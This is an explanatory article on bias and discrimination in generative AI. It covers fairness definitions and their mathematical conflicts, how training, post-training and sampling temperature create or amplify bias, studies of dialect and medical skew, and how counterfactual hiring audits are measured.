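# Bias and discrimination in generative AI: health care, personnel decisions and public administration

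## What do bias and discrimination mean for systems that generate text?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request. Such a system is biased when its output systematically favors or disfavors a group of people. Discrimination is narrower and means unequal treatment that the law forbids. Both became more important in practice when employers, clinics and public authorities began using text generators for work that affects people's lives, such as sorting job applications and summarizing care records. Computer scientists, linguists and lawyers all study the subject, but they often use the same words for different things.

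### From text generator to decision tool

Most of these systems use a language model, a program that continues text. Developers split text into tokens, which are short words or common fragments of longer ones, and adjust the model until it predicts the next token well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the process in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025). Training starts with billions to trillions of tokens, most of them unlabelled and from public sources such as websites. In post-training, which usually follows, developers refine the model with sample answers, or with ratings from people or other AI systems, so that it is more likely to give some replies than others and limits what it produces on sensitive questions. Bias can enter the model during either training or post-training.

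A user can turn a text-generating model into a decision tool with a prompt. For example, an employer can paste in a job advertisement and a CV and ask for a score out of ten. The model generates that score the same way it generates any other text, but a recruiter can use such scores to sort two hundred applications. With other prompts, the same model can rank candidates, shorten a care record to a paragraph, or advise a patient whether to see a doctor. Output without a score can also affect decisions, since a manager who reads only a summary has to rely on the information it kept.

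In its guidance, the EDPS gives the example of a fictional EU institution. A supplier offers the institution a generative system that checks whether job applications meet formal requirements, scores them and suggests whom to interview. After reading the documentation, the institution declines, at least until there are clear signs that the risk of bias has gone and the system's precision has improved. The EDPS adds that the institution might do better with a simple program that counts years of experience.

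### Bias, unequal treatment and unlawful discrimination

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between output and some reference, so whether output counts as biased can depend on the reference chosen. Suppose a model makes seven in ten of its imaginary chief executives men. One could compare that share with the present make-up of the profession or with an ideal of equal shares, as Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) point out in their legal study *Generative Discrimination*. Sometimes output matches neither reference. The study cites a 2023 *Washington Post* test of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, in which pictures of a person receiving social services showed only non-White people, although 63% of US food stamp recipients were White. Researchers call it bias amplification when output is more skewed than the data or the population it reflects.

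Unequal treatment occurs when two people whose cases match in every relevant respect get different results. A model that writes stories full of male surgeons is biased even if it has not affected a decision about anyone. Not every difference in treatment is wrong. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that pregnancy may be essential to a medical decision. A lender, by contrast, may have good reason to ignore an applicant's gender. In *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024) separate bias from the decisions it leads to, which may be ethically unfair or legally discriminatory.

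The legal sense of discrimination depends on protected characteristics, the attributes on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the EU's non-discrimination directives, these are gender, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of such a characteristic. For example, a company discriminates directly if it announces that it will not hire people of a certain ethnicity, which could be lawful only under a narrow exception.

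Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a German employer who demands flawless German for a job that does not need it. A law firm might be allowed to make the same demand, because EU law accepts a rule that serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. If an employer's AI system screens out applicants with an immigrant background, the employer is responsible even if nobody there noticed.

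### Harm by portrayal and harm by allocation

Harms can also be distinguished by what they consist of. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses two terms that have since become standard. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

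They applied the distinction to 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the field muddled. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers often measured stereotyped word associations and justified this by an effect on CV filtering that they had assumed but never tested. The survey predates ChatGPT, the chatbot that the US company OpenAI launched in late 2022, and later audits do test decisions directly. The criticism still applies when someone cites a stereotype score as evidence about hiring.

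*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harm more precisely by separating what an output does from its effect in the world. The harm lies in the effect, which is to further entrench a harmful social hierarchy. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike, as different from everyone else, and as authentic members only if they have the trait in question. It can be flattering, as in the "model minority" myth. Demeaning marks a group as different in a way that takes power from it, without making the trait a test of membership. Erasure flattens important differences, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

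Some harms fit neither category well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality-of-service harm, where a system performs worse for some users. The EDPS guidance gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes many more word errors with certain accents, mostly those of non-native speakers. The categories also overlap. If a summary understates a patient's needs and a manager uses it to allocate home care, the way the patient is portrayed also affects the care they receive.

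### Three measures of fairness

Group parity, also called demographic or statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receives a given result. For example, if 30% of male applicants reach the interview, so should 30% of female applicants. This is easy to check because it requires no information about who was qualified, but without that information the check cannot distinguish a biased tool from a real difference in need. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers group parity well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

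Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Under their definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model of what group membership influences. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by car colour, without using race, still overcharges them because colour acts partly as a proxy, information that stands in for a protected characteristic. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the calculation removes the unfairness because the insurer can then isolate the part of the colour preference that comes from aggression.

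Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, disputes the claim that it amounts to group parity in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argues that parity is a statistical property, and that different causal explanations can fit the same statistics. For any tool that satisfies parity, one can construct a causal explanation that fits the data but makes the tool unfair to individuals.

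A practical measure related to counterfactual fairness is the Unfairness Score, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes as the share of people whose result would change if their group did. Audits of language models use the same idea when they change a name or dialect and run the case again. Anthis and colleagues object that a realistic counterfactual person would differ in more than wording. The objection seems right, but a swap is still useful because it shows whether the model reacts to the name or dialect, even though it doesn't establish full counterfactual fairness.

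Calibration requires that a given score mean the same thing in every group. If a triage tool gives some patients a score of 0.7, about 70% of the men and about 70% of the women with that score should need care. Without calibration, a doctor would have reason to read the same score differently for men and women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns, however, that calibration does not suffice to prevent discrimination. If two groups have the same rate of need, a tool that gave every patient that rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify who needs care.

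### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a tool flags patients for urgent care. In each group, it finds 80% of the patients in need, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| In need of urgent care | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Not in need | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong flags as a share of those not in need | 20% | 5% |

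The tool is equally good at finding need and its flags are equally trustworthy, but a person in group A who needs nothing runs four times the risk of a false alarm. Chouldechova showed that this is arithmetic. Write p for the share of a group in need, PPV for the share of flags that are right, FNR for the share of needy people whom the tool misses and FPR for the share of the others whom it wrongly flags. Then, for any tool that gives a yes or a no:

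FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This gives a false alarm rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. The rates differ only because p differs. Any repair makes another measure worse. To raise group B's false alarm rate to 20% while still finding 16 people in need, the tool would have to issue 16 wrong flags, so only half of its flags in that group would be right. Group parity would require 50 flags in group B, at least 30 of them wrong.

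Even the equality the tool achieves is weaker than calibration. An unflagged person in group A has a 20% chance of being in need (10 of 50), compared with 5% in group B (4 of 80), so the absence of a flag means different things in the two groups.

The problem came to light through COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. Both were right, because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones were recorded as reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores. A calibrated score can have equal group averages among people who have the condition being predicted,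 and also among people who do not, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the condition. Even coming close to all three properties requires coming close to perfect prediction or equal rates. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as software.

One way to reduce the gap in error rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups in which 50% and 30% of cases are positive. At a common cut-off of 0.50, the false-positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and the tool misses 28.2% of positive cases in the first and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 almost equalises both kinds of error. But the share of correct flags in that group then drops from 68.5% to about 54%, by Chouldechova's formula.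 Two people with the same score can also get different results because of their group, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on direct discrimination.

Equal error rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that making predictions worse can lower a group's false-positive rate, and that the rate also falls when more people who will not reoffend enter the pool, even if the court wrongly detains just as many people. Choosing between measures therefore means judging which mistakes matter most in a given setting. A false alarm does more harm when it leads to a fraud investigation, which can ruin a family, than when it leads to an extra check-up. All these measures also assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. Arrest records, as Kusner and colleagues point out, show whom the police caught, so a score can be well calibrated to a record that is itself unfair.

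### Health care, personnel work and public administration

The EDPS warns that bias in generative systems can seriously harm people's rights, and is most concerned about human resource management, medical care and social services, science and engineering, politics and culture, finance, the environment, and public administration. The list is a regulator's judgement and comes without figures. Personnel work, care and public administration stand out because they control access to things people can hardly do without, such as a job, treatment or a benefit, so a biased sentence in these areas can quickly lead to allocational harm.

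Older predictive software had already failed in health care and public administration. A commercial US algorithm chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, although the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and calculated that a correction would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits used whether applicants had Dutch citizenship as a factor. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet fell in 2021, though harsh recovery rules and ignored warnings also caused much of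 the harm.

### What generative systems change

Predictive software of that kind usually reads a table, and its owner can delete the column for sex or nationality, though this may achieve little. A language model reads free text, which contains signs of identity throughout. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that models readily infer personal characteristics of Reddit users from their profiles. Deleting the signs also damages the content. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil.

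The output is open-ended as well. An auditor can easily compare two risk scores, but a letter or a piece of advice can disadvantage someone through its tone or what it leaves out. Often no single reply is objectionable, and the bias shows only across many replies, for example when the well-paid characters are nearly always men. Most generative models also have a random component, as Hacker and colleagues stress, so the same question rarely produces exactly the same answer twice, and an auditor learns little from asking it once.

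Finally, one model serves many uses, and these can have conflicting requirements. Google's Gemini drew criticism in February 2024 for generating images of racially diverse soldiers in historical settings where almost all soldiers had been white. Such variety suits a request for "a doctor" but can make images of the past inaccurate. Measures of fairness between groups also need a defined population, which a huge body of text does not provide. When one model's output feeds into another, the combined system may not be fair even if each model is fair on its own.

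Anthis and colleagues conclude from this that no general-purpose language model can be fair across every context. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically. They recommend the narrower task of evaluating particular uses, which their argument does not rule out. When a hospital uses a model to sort one type of referral, evaluators again have a known group of patients, a definite decision and errors they can count.

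## How does bias enter a generative model, and what makes it grow?

A generative model inherits some bias from the text it learns from. Developers add more through the sample answers and ratings they use in post-training. Users also add bias through the wording of their prompts and the settings that control how the system picks words. The source of a bias affects who can fix it. For example, a hospital can quickly rewrite its prompt but cannot change what a supplier's model learned from the web.

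### Patterns in the training text

A language model learns which words tend to occur together. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that the model depends on these uneven patterns of word use to work. It also learns stereotypes from them. If the training text links Italy with laziness more often than with diligence, a model that predicts the text well will give "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" in a sentence about Italians.

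Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this process through more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. They tested each checkpoint on pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it, and counted how often the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. An unbiased model would do so half the time. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model family, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training (the first pass over large text collections), while the model was also acquiring basic language skills. The model preferred the stereotyped sentence most strongly in pairs whose stereotyped wording was most common in its training text. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 on. The timing makes the training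 text the most plausible explanation for the bias, though it does not prove cause.

The training text does not explain all of the bias, though. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The overall bias score varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. That category contains few sentence pairs, so some of its variation is probably noise.

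Changing the data had erratic effects too. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to even on both of the study's test sets but moved race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a three-to-one blend of two text collections had a stereotype score of 63.5%, higher than the 61.0% and 61.9% for models trained on each collection alone. Developers therefore cannot be sure that removing one suspect source will make a model less biased.

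### Groups missing from the text

Some groups barely appear in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues which found that African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. This is partly because automated filters for low-quality or toxic pages remove a disproportionate amount of text in this dialect. Models trained on what remains often distort the sentiment of what the dialect's speakers write.

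Some of the remaining text is also hostile. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) mentions "mock ebonics" on the web, in which other people parody African American English. A model can therefore be trained on little text written by a group and still learn prejudice against it.

### What post-training adds

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings how to score replies. According to a study that Haq and Saldías cite, reward models are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often give them lower scores. Training a language model to raise its scores from such a reward model pushes it further from the dialect.

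Post-training can also widen a skew for reasons that are hard to find in its data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes the model after each training stage. They asked the versions for a total of 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the version before post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on sample answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. If the first version wrote about women in half of its stories, the last would write about women in about 76%.

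The final model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The version before post-training already showed this tendency, and each stage widened the gap. Some old stereotypes remained, with carpenters and mechanics still overwhelmingly male. The sample answers do not explain the shift, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and their mentions of the 15 occupations mostly concerned men. Gadhia and colleagues did not identify another cause, and they studied only one fairly small model.

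### The prompt and its context

How a user asks a question can affect how biased a model's answer is. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model) rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the African American English versions less favourably, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When one prompt contained both versions, the gaps generally widened. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference grew by 52% on average. A recruiter who asks for a ranking may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks for separate scores. Models also tend to favour the first-listed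 candidate, which is a separate source of bias.

Irrelevant details in a prompt can also act as proxies. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added sentences about 32 circumstances, such as insurance or means of arrival, to the records of 220 emergency visits. For about three quarters of these circumstances, GPT-4o mini's urgency score depended on whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. Arrival by ambulance made a case look more urgent, and in the hospital's data White patients came by ambulance more often than equally ill Black patients. Zhang concludes that the model would favour White patients, but did not directly measure a racial gap in the scores. The ambulance sentence also mentioned a delay in finding transport, so it is unclear which detail the model reacted to.

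### How picking words amplifies a bias

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose that 70% of the nurses in the training text are women and that the model has learned this proportion exactly. When a story needs a pronoun for a nurse, the model gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30%. If the procedure picks at random according to these probabilities, about 70% of the nurses in a large batch of stories will be women, as in the training text. If it always picks the most likely word, all of them will be women. The model's probabilities are accurate in both cases, so the increase from 70% to 100% comes from the picking procedure.

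Most systems work somewhere between these two extremes, with a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the nurses this gives:

share of women = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

| Temperature | Women among the generated nurses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
| Close to 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% |

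Raising the temperature brings the shares closer together, but it also makes all kinds of unlikely words more common, which soon damages the text. Gadhia and colleagues saw this type of effect in their stories, where each standard step up in temperature multiplied the odds of a female worker by 0.71, presumably because a woman was already the likelier choice for many of the occupations. When many employers use one model with the same settings, the same amplified skew can appear at all of them.

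### 36,000 invented patients

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the amplification of bias in medicine. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model invented patients with each of 18 medical conditions, in response to ten wordings of the request run 100 times each, for 36,000 short case descriptions in total. The prompts specified a US population. The researchers compared the race and sex of the invented patients with published US statistics for each condition, and counted a difference of more than 20 percentage points as significant misrepresentation. The figures for the older GPT-4 come from an earlier study by Zack and colleagues.

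| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

For half of the conditions, o3-mini's share of Black patients exceeded the real share by about 44 percentage points or more. Both models also overstated the share of whichever sex is the majority in reality, as a low temperature does in the nurse example.

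The racial result needs a further explanation, because picking the most likely patient would often produce a White one. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning traces and found that the model justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and never cited figures. This reasoning confuses a group's risk with its share of patients. If a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else, that group accounts for 31% of patients. If a model picks a member of the group every time because of the higher risk, the group will make up 100% of the patients it generates.

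Twenty traces are too few to establish that this is the main cause. The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose because Zack and colleagues used different prompts, although naming the United States should have helped the newer models. Any one of these patients would be unremarkable in a textbook, but a medical school that generated all its teaching cases this way would give students a badly distorted picture of who gets which disease. The study did not test whether the skew changes a diagnosis.

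### How models infer identity from writing

The invented patients had a stated race and sex. Real users seldom state theirs, but their writing contains clues, because vocabulary and style differ on average by age, sex and region. These differences help predict the next word, so training a model on prediction tends to make it sensitive to them. Researchers look for this sensitivity with a probe, a small classifier used to predict a characteristic of the writer from the model's internal activity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes earlier work in which probes recovered writers' age and gender from social media posts and online reviews. A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the information affects any answer.

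Kearney and colleagues therefore tested the answers, using 8,011 real conversations that 1,396 people had held with 21 chatbots. The participants had also reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. The researchers placed a whole conversation before a new question, such as whether a two-day headache calls for a doctor, and worded the question the same way every time. They ran every combination of conversation and question on Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, with roughly 100 questions in each of five applications. None of the correct answers depended on who was asking.

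| Application | Main differences |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | Both models tended to send non-White users to a doctor more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. They sent older users less often. |
| Legal information | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users favourable answers more often than men. Qwen3 favoured Black users over White users. |
| Government benefits | Both models told women and non-binary users less often than men that they were eligible. |
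| Politically charged facts | Women, non-binary and Hispanic users got more liberal answers. Black and older users got more conservative ones. |
| Salary advice | Non-White and older users got lower figures. Llama 3 suggested higher figures for women than for men. |

In some applications, more than half of the questions drew significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. The differences were small, however. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. For the yes-or-no questions, the average effects of gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. Even shifts of this size are statistically significant because each question was tested in thousands of conversations. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where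 a slight influence has the most effect.

Style may not be the only cause. The conversations also differ in subject, and some users may have said outright who they were. This makes little difference to someone using a chatbot, because the earlier conversation stays in the context either way.

### What models say about a group and how they treat it

A model can describe a group favorably and still produce more negative descriptions of its members when only indirect cues identify them. Hofmann and colleagues showed this with a method from sociolinguistics. They gave twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English ("I be so happy" or "I am so happy") and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The strongest associations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the researchers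 asked directly about African Americans, but all negative, such as "lazy", when dialect was the only cue.

The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for dialect speakers and 22.8% for the others. No court decides cases this way, so the figures show that dialect can change a decision, but not how often it would in practice.

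Bai and colleagues (2025) used word associations to look for the same gap. A model has to assign each word in a list, such as "reliable" or "resistant", to one of two groups, such as White or Black patients. The score is the share of positive words assigned to the first group plus the share of negative words assigned to the second, minus one. An even split gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a complete stereotype gives 1. According to Haq and Saldías, GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests but clear bias on the word-association test, most of all for race.

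Jia, Wen and colleagues (*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, 2026) repeated the test with medical terms on ten models in mid-2025. All ten had positive average scores. The overall mean was 0.38, and the mean for race was 0.61. GPT-4o scored 0.997 when it sorted words about compliance between White and Black patients. In separate tasks, the models decided which of two people fitted a description, and 66.4% of their decisions followed the stereotype.

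In Jia and colleagues' data, cases with stronger associations led to fewer discriminatory decisions (the odds ratios are all below one), although they say that stronger associations predict such decisions. They suggest that safety training overcorrects when a stereotype is obvious, but did not test this. On health insurance, GPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype even though the association score was at its maximum. Word associations are therefore a poor substitute for testing the decision itself, much as Blodgett and colleagues warned about older stereotype scores.

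Newer dialect tests confirm the indirect bias but make the contrast with direct mentions less clear. In the side-by-side ratings by Kondapally and colleagues, telling the model which tweet was in African American English widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. They present this as contradicting Hofmann's result, but it may not, because they named a dialect and Hofmann named a group of people. A model that has learned to praise African Americans may still rate a text lower when told it is in their dialect. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the tests don't show how large the gap is in the strongest models of late 2026.

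### Does post-training remove, hide or reverse bias?

The best evidence that post-training hides bias comes from comparing the same model before and after it. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B. The rate of biased answers to explicit questions about race fell from 49.6% to 8.13%, but bias rose significantly on an indirect test in which the model assigned "black" or "white" to negative words. The paper attributes this to the trained model treating the two words as colours when the context is ambiguous, and so not drawing on what it learned about race. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found a similar pattern in two small Llama 3.2 models. With more post-training, explicit bias kept falling, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed about the same.

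In three small models, Yahia and colleagues disrupted the processing of the word that names the group, then restored parts of each model's internal activity with values copied from the same model before or after post-training. Values from either version restored the stereotyped preference about equally well, which suggests that post-training had left the underlying associations in place.

The evidence that post-training removes bias is weaker. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all models without post-training favoured their own group over others, but only some of the post-trained models did. Post-training may have removed the bias, but the result fits hiding equally well, because the prompts mention the groups openly. When Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with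 GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, direct statements about African Americans became much more favourable, from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the associations with the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues argue that feedback data contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such examples.

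There is direct evidence that training a model against a bias can reverse it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to prefer answers that contradict stereotypes. The model's stereotype score, for which 50 is neutral, kept falling during training, and the paper warns that the bias reverses without precise control. Training on equal numbers of stereotyped and contrary examples rarely took the score below 50. Such overcorrection may explain why hiring bias has reversed between generations of commercial models, but outsiders can only infer this because they cannot test those models at each stage of training.

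### When models learn from model-written text

Model-generated text ends up on the web and in the training data of later models, so a skew can grow from one model to the next. In the nurse example, suppose each new model is trained only on stories the previous model generated at a temperature of 0.5. The share of women rises from 70% to 84% in the first round, 97% in the second and 99.9% in the third.

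Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran such a loop with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds. After each round, the researchers measured how well it recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies, and combined the differences into a gap score. They tested four set-ups, combining two ways of generating biographies (continuing the opening words of real ones or imitating three examples) with two ways of training (training the same model further each round or starting again from an earlier copy).

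| Set-up | Gap score before the loop | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, real openings | 13.18 | 19.38 |
| Same model, three examples | 13.18 | 13.45 |
| Earlier copy, real openings | 13.18 | 17.92 |
| Earlier copy, three examples | 13.18 | 18.90 |

With the same model and real openings, the errors followed existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. In the set-up that ended near its starting point, the gap had reached 18.82 in the second round. By the fifth, the model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%, so the gap probably shrank because the model had become worse overall.

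Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. In the set-up with the largest final gap, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which is easy for a model to predict when the model wrote most of it. The general knowledge score fell from 42.1% to 32.1% over the five rounds, so a developer who tracked it would have noticed a problem. The first round supports their argument better, because the gap rose to 15.84 while the knowledge score barely changed.

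Commercial developers do not train on model-written text alone. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which keeping enough human-written text in the training data prevented or limited the loss of quality, but they did not test whether this also keeps bias from growing.

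## How is discrimination by a language model measured?

The usual test is a counterfactual audit. An auditor gives a model the same case twice, changing only the signal of a protected characteristic, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. The result depends on how the auditor asks the question, which signal the auditor changes and how often the model's answer varies even when the case stays the same.

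### From fictitious applicants to language models

Social scientists developed the method to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. They chose names that were far more common in one racial group according to birth records. They then asked 30 people about each name and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African American in the records but which many people did not read that way. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly gave one CV of each kind a Black-sounding name. Any systematic difference in callbacks therefore had to come from the names.

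Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a call. Of the employers who treated the two groups differently, 111 favoured the White-sounding names and 46 the Black-sounding ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out several weaknesses in their study: a callback is not a job, some employers may not notice a name, and people with distinctive names may not be typical of their group.

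Testing a language model is much cheaper, since it requires no voice mailboxes or postal addresses. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the name, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Then they gave a model the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the applicant's interview answers, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Similar ratings across groups could mean that a model was fair or that it had missed the clues, so they also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.

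Gaebler and colleagues first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 there was almost no difference. These estimates were imprecise, and the groups may also have differed in their qualifications. Swapping the names on the same application rules out differences in qualifications, but it mainly detects direct discrimination. A model that gave lower ratings for certain postcodes but was unaffected by names would pass this test, even if postcode was a proxy for race.

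### One audit, four figures

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair are identical except for the name, which is typical of group A in one and of group B in the other.

| | B advances | B does not advance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A advances | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| A does not advance | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The auditor can calculate four figures from this table:

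callback gap = 30% − 28% = 2 percentage points

flip rate = (60 + 40)/1,000 = 10%

selection ratio = 28%/30% = 0.93

McNemar's statistic = (|60 − 40| − 1)²/(60 + 40) = 3.61

McNemar's test shows whether the gap could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 100 pairs with different outcomes. If the name has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour A or B, so the auditor should expect a split of about 50 to 50. The test statistic here is 3.61, just below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

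However, whether the result is significant depends on the "− 1" in the formula, a common correction for the fact that pairs come in whole numbers. Without it, the statistic is 4.00, which is significant. An exact calculation gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven. An auditor who chose the formula after seeing the data could therefore decide whether the result counted as significant. It is more sensible to treat the result as weak evidence of a small advantage for A and to test more pairs. With 4,000 pairs in the same proportions, the statistic would be 15.6, and the result would be significant with either formula.

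The selection ratio comes from US employment practice. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact. The model in the example passes easily. But the ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If 6% of A-candidates and 4% of B-candidates advanced, the gap would still be two points, but the ratio would be 0.67, about the same as for Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers. The ratio also ignores sample size, so a model that advanced three of ten A-candidates and two of ten B-candidates would fail. And because the rule concerns disparate impact, passing it does not rule out direct discrimination.

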